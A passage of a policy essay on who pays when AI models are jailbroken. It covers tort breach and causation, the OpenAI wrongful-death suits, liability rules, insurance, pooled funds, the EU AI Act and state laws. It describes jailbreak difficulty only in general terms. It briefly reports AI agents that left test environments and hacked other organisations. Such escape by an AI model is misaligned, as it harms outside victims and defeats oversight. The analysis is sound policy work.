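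The patient must next prove breach, which means that the developer did less than a careful company would have done. A successful jailbreak isn't enough to prove this, since AISI found one for every system it had tested. The law professor Anat Lior points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a jury consider a claim without further evidence of carelessness when a model clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. A jailbreak that takes 10 minutes with a public technique might justify inferring fault, but one that takes an expert seven hours probably would not.

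The patient also has to prove causation. In California, Ayanian explains, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. A developer could reply that the criminal would have got the same help from an open-weight model. If that is true, the defence also makes economic sense. In the earlier example, half of the prevented harm would move to other models, so the best share for the developer to bear was 50%. A court would reach the same share by excluding harm that would have happened anyway.

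In practice, though, nobody can be sure what the criminal would have done, and the victim normally bears the burden of proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some victims won't sue the developer at all, because they never learn that AI was involved.

Finally, the developer can blame the criminal who misused the model. US courts now tend to accept this defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. Developers publish long reports on how attackers might misuse their models, so they would struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a vague concept, which courts can stretch to avoid imposing liability they think unfair. Some courts have also shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. States have differed widely on this, and they may differ as much on jailbreaks.

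### Whether circumvention excuses the developer

OpenAI has already argued in court that a claim is weaker if the user bypassed its safeguards. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. In its reply, OpenAI attributed the death to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Euronews, 2025). According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025), the company argued that Raine had bypassed the chatbot's safeguards, in breach of its terms of use. It also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

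The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Claims Journal (2025) reported. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block certain requests, and used it to protect copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, the burden of the precaution, Hand's *B*, may have been small. The two sides also disagree about the facts, and OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats.

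OpenAI thus blames the user for the bypass, while the family says it shows that the safeguards failed. The family's view is supported by an established principle of US tort law, under which defendants who carelessly fail to guard against someone else's misconduct aren't excused when that misconduct happens. A guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked, for example, is still at fault if a burglar gets in. Developers build safeguards because they expect people to try to get round them, so such an attempt can hardly excuse every weakness.

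A developer can't be negligent every time a jailbreak succeeds, because no known safeguard stops them all. A court that ignored how difficult the bypass was would in effect be imposing strict liability.

The most sensible test is how hard the safeguards were to bypass. Some tricks, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction, are old and well known, so a developer that hasn't defended against them has a poor excuse. It has a much better excuse if the attacker needed a new technique and many hours of expert work. If someone else had already published the technique, the court would also need to know how much time the developer had to block it.

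Under such a test, measurements of resistance like AISI's could become evidence in court. A developer would then have a legal reason to make jailbreaks harder even if it couldn't make them impossible. It would have no such reason if courts always accepted circumvention as an excuse.

The defence is also stronger in Raine's case than it would be against a stranger. Raine was both the user and the person who died, so OpenAI can argue that his own conduct should reduce or defeat the claim. The patient in the hospital example did nothing wrong and never agreed to any terms of use, so the developer can blame only the criminal.

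### The state of the lawsuits

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Raine's suit is among them. Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases together but isn't a ruling on who is right. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge could take over. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the company can be held legally responsible.

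Other suits involve victims who were not using ChatGPT. One ChatGPT user killed his mother and then himself, which led to a state suit over her death and a federal suit over his. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), both suits allege negligence and strict liability, and in April a federal judge let the federal suit continue alongside the state one. If both reach judgment, they could show how much a claim depends on whether the victim was the user.

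Also in April, seven families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada sued OpenAI. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*, reports that they call ChatGPT's design inherently dangerous and say the company decided not to warn the police about the attacker. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes later suits with a new allegation, that public-relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to refer the attacker's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this. If the families prove the allegation, the company could not argue, as it did in the Florida case, that it had no way of knowing.

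On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main accusation in the eight suits is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. Some complaints also allege that its guardrails are easy to circumvent. Easy circumvention helps the plaintiff in a case about what a company told the public, because it suggests that the claims were false.

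These suits mostly concern ChatGPT's design, its effect on vulnerable users and the failure to warn. None directly tests the typical jailbreak, in which an attacker defeats serious safeguards to harm a stranger. Courts may decide in these cases whether a developer owes a duty to strangers and whether a chatbot is a product, but that would leave open how much jailbreak resistance is enough. Even those two questions may go unanswered, because most tort claims settle before judgment.

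### How much of the harm comes back

In the running example, suppose that victims recover half of their loss in one case out of five, and that the developer pays for the harm in no other way. The developer then pays for 10% of the harm. It spends $10 million a year on resistance and pays $20 million of the $200 million of harm that remains. If courts accepted the circumvention defence in half of the cases that victims would otherwise win, the developer's share would fall to 5% and the harm would rise by $83 million.

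Delay weakens the incentive too. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a final judgment often takes several years and can take decades. If the developer pays five years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, a 10% share is equivalent to only 6.2% paid today. The developer then spends $5.8 million, and $254 million of harm remains.

Legal fees have the opposite effect, as long as they rise with the number of claims. If the developer spends $1 on lawyers for every $2 it pays to victims, its share rises from 10% to 15% (ignoring delay), its spending on resistance rises to $14.5 million, and the harm falls to $163 million. The legal fees give the developer a reason to prevent harm even though victims receive none of that money.

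These figures assume that the developer pays damages whether or not it was careful, as under strict liability. Under negligence, it owes no damages if it spends the full $53.2 million that due care requires. At a 10% share, it does better to spend $10 million and pay $20 million in damages, for a total of $30 million. At 25%, the cheapest careless choice also costs $53.2 million, and above that share the developer does best to take due care.

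| Share that victims recover from a careless developer | Spending under strict liability ($ million) | Harm left ($ million) | Spending under negligence ($ million) | Harm left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| 20% | 18.3 | 141 | 18.3 | 141 |
| 30% | 24.6 | 115 | 53.2 | 63 |
| 50% | 34.7 | 89 | 53.2 | 63 |

Negligence can therefore produce more care than strict liability when victims recover only part of their losses. In practice, the jump would be less sharp because, as Ramakrishnan notes, even a careful developer may be wrongly found liable or settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

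When few victims win their cases, a court may prevent more harm by requiring defences that competitors already use than by requiring the ideal amount of care. At a 10% share, carelessness costs the developer $30 million, so it would ignore a standard that costs $53.2 million to meet but would meet one that costs $25 million. The lower standard would reduce the harm from $200 million to $114 million.

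### Why partial liability can be best

Making someone pay for more of the harm is not always an improvement. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, shows this with a mathematical model in which a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software, using an AI model that helps both. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one. The bank may get the AI model first, as Anthropic's trusted partners did with Mythos 5. Liability for a breach gives the bank a reason to use this head start well.

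Greater liability makes the bank search harder. But the attacker expects the bank to repair the flaws and hurries to find one first. Suppose higher liability leads the bank to spend another $6 million on its search. This would prevent $8 million of expected harm if the attacker carried on as before, but because the attacker speeds up, it prevents only $5 million. The extra spending then costs more than it saves, so the lower liability was better.

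A longer head start lets the bank do more of its work while the attacker has no access. Gans finds that the best level of liability then stays the same or rises, and that full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But everyone else has to wait for the AI model, so if wide access is valuable enough, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better. These results apply when the bank starts with few flaws for an attacker to exploit.

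In Gans's model the bank is liable, so the results don't directly show how much an AI developer should pay. But the same kind of race can happen with jailbreaks. Someone who has found one and expects a patch within days has a reason to use it quickly or sell it to many people at once. Faster patching would then prevent less harm than a developer might expect from past attacks. This is a reason to doubt that a 100% share is always best, but it does little to justify a share of 5% or 10% when developers haven't made cheap improvements.

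### The dispute over strict liability

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Duke law professor Keith Porcaro argues that courts should hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable for the harm it causes, as they do people who blast with dynamite. His reason is that some risk to computer systems remains however careful a developer is, because guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Anthropic's view that no model is likely to be fully jailbreak-proof supports this premise. Strict liability would also spare juries from using cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. They would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which may be just as hard.

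Porcaro admits that the argument may fail in court, because judges have traditionally decided whether an activity is ultrahazardous by its risk of physical harm. Data theft and financial loss may not count. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. But he thinks negligence liability can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The history of software vendors is less encouraging, because licences and the economic-loss rule kept many victims from recovering anything.

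Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for misuse even if courts would accept it. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability would make the developer pay, although it did nothing wrong and most of the model's students are honest. Because a developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its model, making it pay all the costs can drive useful products off the market.

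In the running example with full compensation, the developer bears yearly costs of $116 million under strict liability. Under negligence it bears $53.2 million, and the victims bear the other $63 million. Suppose the model earns the developer $80 million a year before these costs and is worth another $100 million to users and other people. The total benefit of $180 million then exceeds the total cost, but the developer would withdraw the model under strict liability and keep selling it under negligence. If other people gained nothing, the model would do more harm than good, and only strict liability would lead the developer to withdraw it.

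A government could in theory subsidise developers for the benefits they give to others, but Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy would not change how a developer treats a particular request. A developer that has to pay whenever someone misuses a piece of code has a reason to refuse to provide it, even when most people who ask for it are harmless.

The earlier classifier example shows how this could happen. The strict setting stopped nine more harmful requests a day than the loose one, at a cost to the developer of $433 each, but it also blocked 19,500 more harmless requests. If each of these blocks cost the user $1, which the developer ignores, the total cost was $2,600 for each additional harmful request stopped. If a missed request did $1,000 of damage, a developer that had to pay for all the harm from missed requests would choose the strict setting, although the loose setting would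 be better overall.

Kahn reports growing support for strict liability but also warns that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. It could restrict open-source AI because a developer that gives its model away can't stop misuse or charge enough to cover the damages. A company that has to pay for what its customers do with its model may prefer to offer the final service itself, where it has more control.

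### Proposed laws in the United States

Legislators could settle some of these questions before the courts do. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. The bill would make both the agents' operators and their developers liable under civil and criminal law. Six days later, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) described Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

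Trahan's draft addresses the main gap in incentives, because third parties have no other way to make the developer pay. But both proposals focus on agents, which act directly on computer systems, so they might not cover a jailbreak that only gets a model to write instructions for a weapon.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability instead. Limits on liability for mass harm could greatly weaken incentives, even if they didn't affect ordinary claims. In the version of the running example where disasters account for three-quarters of the expected harm, suppose courts would otherwise make the developer pay 10% of every loss. Exempting disasters completely would cut its share of the expected harm to 2.5%, and it would then spend nothing on resistance. Even without an exemption, courts can't collect more than the developer has.

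### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which is disputed in the United States. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable uses.

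Victims may also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's actions contributed to the damage alongside the defect, but it lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was partly at fault. A developer could therefore use a defense like OpenAI's in Raine against a user who had bypassed the safeguards, but not against someone else whom that user harmed.

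Someone harmed by a jailbroken model would have to show that the model was defective. A court might well decide that people are entitled to expect protection against a jailbreak that has been public for months, but not against every new one. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But it generally can't avoid liability by pointing to the product's age if it controls the software and failed to supply a necessary safety update. This gives developers of closed models more reason to keep patching them.

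Many victims of jailbreaks will get nothing from the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. A company that loses millions to a cyberattack or a person who suffers only a financial loss has to rely on other law. If losses like these made up half of the harm in the running example, the directive could not raise the developer's share above 50%, even if every other victim won full compensation.

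## Whether a developer could pay for a disaster

A court can hold a developer liable for all the harm done with its model, but it can't collect more than the developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of damage the same as one that causes $30,000, because either would cost them everything they own.

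Suppose jailbreaks of one developer's model have a 1% chance each year of leading to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can pay no more than that after a disaster, so its expected payment is at most $1 billion a year. Even under a perfect liability law, it would bear only 10% of the expected harm.

Suppose also that spending on resistance works as it did in the running example, so the first $10 million a year halves the chance of a disaster. If a developer spends *z* million dollars a year, the expected harm is 10,000/(1 + *z*/10) million dollars. A developer that bears a share *s* of that harm raises its spending until (1 + *z*/10)² = 1,000*s*.

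| Developer's share | Yearly spending ($ million) | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 148 | 0.06% | 632 |
| 50% | 214 | 0.04% | 447 |
| 100% (best for society) | 306 | 0.03% | 316 |

The developer worth $100 billion spends less than a third of the best amount, which leaves a disaster about three times as likely as it should be. It also has no financial reason to limit the damage from an attack once it passes $100 billion.

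Shavell points out that such companies also take on too many risky activities. This developer's own yearly cost is $190 million, which is $90 million in spending plus $100 million in expected damages. The cost to everyone is $1,090 million. The developer would gain from releasing a model that earns it $200 million a year, even if the model's total benefits fell far short of $1,090 million.

Negligence again leads to more care than strict liability only if the developer's share is above about 25%, which here means a company worth more than $250 billion. The choice of rule therefore makes no difference to a company worth $100 billion.

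### What developers own

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites, for scale, the estimated $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina and the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That would just cover the damage from Katrina, but less than 1% of the cost of the pandemic.

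Victims might not get even that much. Anthropic had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, so its suppliers could be competing with victims for the same money. A company's market value is an even less reliable source of compensation, because its shares would probably collapse after a disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous liability unfair.

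### What insurers cover now

Insurance could add to what victims can collect, but developers have been able to buy very little of it. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of a trillion-dollar loss. OpenAI had also considered a captive, an insurance company it would own, which would set money aside for claims but bring in none from outside.

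Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the October 2026 filing for its planned share sale. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company said its safeguards might be bypassed and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

Insurers are removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 US insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Not every insurer will use the exclusions it has obtained, and AIG said it had no current plans to. In September,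 most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have started to cover AI explicitly.

These exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. They could slightly increase the pressure on developers, because a business without insurance cover has more reason to choose a model that is hard to jailbreak. But the business can rarely recover much of a loss from the developer. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

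A few insurers sell specialist AI policies. CSIS puts the limits at up to $25 million per client from Armilla and up to $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Their conditions vary:

- Munich Re agrees a target with the client, such as an error rate, and pays if the AI system does worse.
- Beazley asks structured questions about how the client governs its use of AI.
- Harbor, a start-up, plans to monitor a client's AI agents, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

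None of these insurers is known to charge less for a model that is harder to jailbreak. They don't publish their pricing formulas, so some may take resistance into account privately. But jailbreaks don't seem to be the industry's main concern. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) lists four loss scenarios from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective answer that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. A jailbreak could lead to some of these, but it isn't listed as a separate scenario.

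### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Shavell found that the effect on safety depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their clients are. Suppose the developer in the example has to insure against the full $1 trillion. An insurer that can measure the risk would charge about $10 billion a year for a model with no safeguards and $316 million for one with the best level of spending. The developer would then spend $306 million on resistance. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would spend nothing. That is worse than having no insurance, in which case it would spend $90 million to protect its own assets.

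Partial insurance can also help. By the reasoning in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), an accurately priced policy for $150 billion would raise the developer's share from 10% to 25% and its spending to $148 million. A policy for $300 million, the most OpenAI reportedly had, would raise spending by only about $150,000 a year.

The law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell finds that this may be better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't see how careful a developer is, because it doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to be careful. But it would shut out smaller developers, including some whose models would do more good than harm.

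### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cover against computer attacks since the late 1990s, and in principle they could have used premiums to make their clients more secure. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, summarised by CSIS, that this largely failed. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed further attacks.

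Insurers had no good way to see inside their clients' systems and never systematically pooled their data on incidents. EconoFact is somewhat more favourable, saying that insurers gave better advice on safeguards as they gained data. But regulators also became more active after an attack on a major US oil pipeline, so any improvement may not be entirely due to insurers.

The questions cyber insurers already ask may be of little use for AI. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company wants to sell insurers the evidence they lack, so she has an interest in saying this.

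Jailbreak resistance should be easier to check than the security of thousands of ordinary businesses. There are only a few leading developers, and an insurer could pay experts to attack each model. A thousand hours at the earlier rate of $200 an hour would cost $200,000, less than 0.1% of a $316 million premium. But the insurer would struggle to turn the result into a price, because nobody knows how much less likely a disaster becomes if a model takes experts seven hours to break instead of 10 minutes.

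Losses are also hard to spread across so few clients. An insurer of 100,000 houses can predict roughly how many will burn down each year, but one that covers five developers can't rely on averages. Even if each developer paid $10 billion a year in premiums, the insurer would need 20 years to collect enough for one trillion-dollar claim. One universal jailbreak might also work on several developers' models and lead to several claims at once. The Institute for Law & AI notes that volatile losses require insurers to hold more capital. Insurers could still test jailbreak resistance and price moderate losses, but they would need government backing to cover the largest ones.

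### Damages for near misses

If a developer couldn't pay for a disaster afterward, a court could charge it for the risk beforehand. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages that "pull forward" the liability for disasters too large to compensate. A developer sued over a smaller incident would compensate the victim for the actual harm and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

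For example, a terrorist might use a jailbroken model to make a virus that infects a few people and then dies out. Ordinary damages would cover only the harm to those people. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer can't pay $900 billion of the loss, so $9 billion of expected harm a year goes unpaid. If there is a 20% chance each year of such a near miss, punitive damages of $45 billion per near miss would make up the difference. The developer could afford that, and its spending would rise from $90 million to $306 million. If the chance were only 5%, the damages would have to be $180 billion. The developer couldn't pay that, so it would bear about 60% of the expected harm and spend $235 million.

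This assumes that the developer's spending reduces near misses and disasters equally. But the developer might focus on stopping amateurs, who cause most of the small incidents, and neglect the experts who could cause a catastrophe. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies could eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the larger danger. He therefore wants the damages to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. Elsewhere, he accepts that his proposal can't deter disasters that are unlikely to produce smaller incidents first.

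Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. If the true chance of disaster were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the right award in the first case would be $4.5 billion, not $45 billion. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to dispute the estimate, and an even stronger one to conceal the near miss. Weil has since combined the idea with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

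### Pooled funds and shared liability

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, which private insurers would not cover on their own at a price power companies could afford. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute up to a limit.

A pool can compensate victims without making developers more careful. Suppose five developers, each worth $100 billion, pay $20 billion each into a fund and can't get it back. If one causes a disaster, victims can collect up to $180 billion instead of $100 billion. But each developer now has only $80 billion left to lose, so its spending on jailbreak resistance falls from $90 million to $79 million. The pool could increase that spending only if each developer's contribution depended on how well its models resist jailbreaks.

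CSIS doubts that the nuclear model would suit AI, because reactors are few and their locations are known, while thousands of businesses use the same AI model. This objection is good for a defect that harms all those businesses at once, but weaker for a jailbreak, which could lead to a single identifiable disaster, much like a reactor accident. Investigators would still have to establish which model the attacker used.

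Friedman proposes that when a leading developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the others should cover the rest. The responsible developer would lose its $100 billion and the other four up to $100 billion each, so victims could collect up to $500 billion. The responsible developer would still pay 10% of the damage, so it would spend more on jailbreak resistance only if the other four, who would now have a reason to monitor it, pressured it to. If the five could agree on what was best for them jointly, each would spend $214 million on resistance.

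Free riding could prevent such an agreement. If one developer raised its spending from $90 million to $100 million, the expected harm would fall by $91 million. The five developers would save $45 million together but only $9 million each, so none would spend the extra $10 million on its own. Each would also prefer to let the others do the monitoring. Developers outside the scheme, perhaps in another country, would contribute nothing.

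Friedman expects developers to respond with safety agreements, outside audits and mutual insurance that offers more cover to safer members. He thinks genuine safety agreements would survive a challenge under competition law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. That exemption could be dangerous in an industry with so few companies, because developers could use meetings about safety to agree to delay products, keep prices high or set standards that a new competitor can't afford to meet. A narrow exemption for sharing jailbreaks and test results would carry less risk.

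The formula for dividing the bill should also account for jailbreak resistance. Friedman suggests estimating each developer's riskiness from inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue, but none of these falls when a developer makes its model harder to jailbreak. Adding the results of independent attacks on each model would reward resistance directly.

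## Whether rules and fines close the gap

Courts and insurers act mostly after someone has suffered a loss, and neither can collect a trillion dollars from a company worth $100 billion. A regulator can fine a developer for weak safeguards before any attacker has exploited them, or keep a model off the market, and it doesn't need a victim who can prove what happened. How much regulation adds to the developer's incentive depends on what the rules require, who checks compliance and what the penalties are.

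### Developers' own policies

Developers wrote the first such rules for themselves in frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

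Nine of these twelve policies rely on capability thresholds. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Conditions for holding back a release also appear in nine of the twelve policies.

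The wording of a developer's threshold determines whether a rival's carelessness changes what the developer must do. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, so its duty stays the same however helpful other companies' models become. Meta's thresholds depend on what its model would "uniquely" enable. If a competitor's easily broken model already gives the same help, Meta's policy may require nothing more. As with Anthropic's severity scale, Meta's approach makes some economic sense, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others.

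A company can also avoid a threshold by testing half-heartedly. Only seven of the twelve policies include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. All twelve provide for updates, so a company whose model crosses a threshold at an inconvenient time can change the policy. Unless a law makes the policy binding, a company that breaks it loses only some of its reputation.

### Why biological misuse is best defended

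Frontier safety policies may help explain why the model Davies described took hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only minutes for other harmful requests. By METR's list, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware, so the reason can't be that the policies ignore all other harms.

If capability thresholds decide where developers spend money on jailbreak resistance, resistance should rise in each subject as models cross the threshold for it, and this seems to have happened. Models approached the biological thresholds first. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that its deep research model was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, both because of the risk of biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI didn't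 treat a model as High capability in cybersecurity until February 2026. Later that year, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

However, biology is also easier to defend because it has fewer innocent uses. The people who write a company's policy may also choose its safeguards, in which case the policy reflects their priorities but doesn't cause them.

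The policies explain much less about how well a developer defends its models overall. Google DeepMind and xAI both had policies covering biological weapons and cyberattacks, yet Timm and colleagues found the two companies' models far cheaper to break than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. xAI's Grok 4.5 improved on its predecessor mainly in biology. A policy can lead a developer to focus a small budget on the worst danger without increasing that budget.

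### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the most advanced models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must evaluate these models (including by deliberately attacking them), reduce the systemic risks they find, and report serious incidents.

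A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that it can show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers misuse, a developer goes through several steps before releasing a model:

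1. It writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable.
2. It identifies and analyses the risks of the particular model.
3. If the risks aren't acceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
4. It reports what it has done to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

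The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises Measure 5.1 of the code as a duty to have appropriate safeguards throughout the model's life, so that systemic risks stay acceptable. The safeguards must also be robust enough against deliberate attack, and the measure gives jailbreaking as an example. The measure sets no minimum number of hours or dollars that an attack must take, and the developer defines what level of risk is acceptable.

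The code's opening principles make this stricter than it sounds. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. A developer whose model can be jailbroken in 10 minutes would struggle to defend its safeguards as state of the art if jailbreaking its rivals' models takes hours. The principles also count it as progress when a safeguard blocks dangerous biology without obstructing useful biology, so a developer can't treat refusing everything as the ideal.

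Outside experts also have to assess the model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must be qualified and independent, and the developer must give them adequate access. But a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one that has already passed, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. When a developer does use outside evaluators, it generally chooses them itself, which was the weakness of the Common Criteria for software.

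The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a recall. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with an annual turnover below €500 million.

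The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A successful jailbreak therefore doesn't lead to a fine by itself. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed to assess the risk properly or had left the model with inadequate safeguards. It also considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments made under the code. The developer can respond before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

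Nobody yet knows how strictly the EU will enforce its AI Act. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents left test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews called this the first test of enforcement in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, so lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents. The incidents weren't jailbreaks, but the case will give developers their first evidence of how likely a fine is.

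### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside evaluators. The law thus makes a voluntary policy partly binding, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

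The law lets each developer decide what to promise. A developer that publicly commits to its model withstanding 20 hours of expert attack risks a penalty if the model lasts only 15, while a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is so vague that a developer can hardly ever break it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a universal jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody uses to cause harm generally doesn't count as one.

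New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a particular type of classifier into law, but a weaker one against requiring a result, such as a minimum time that a model must withstand an attack, because a legislature could let developers choose the method and let a regulator update the minimum.

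### The proposed federal duty of care

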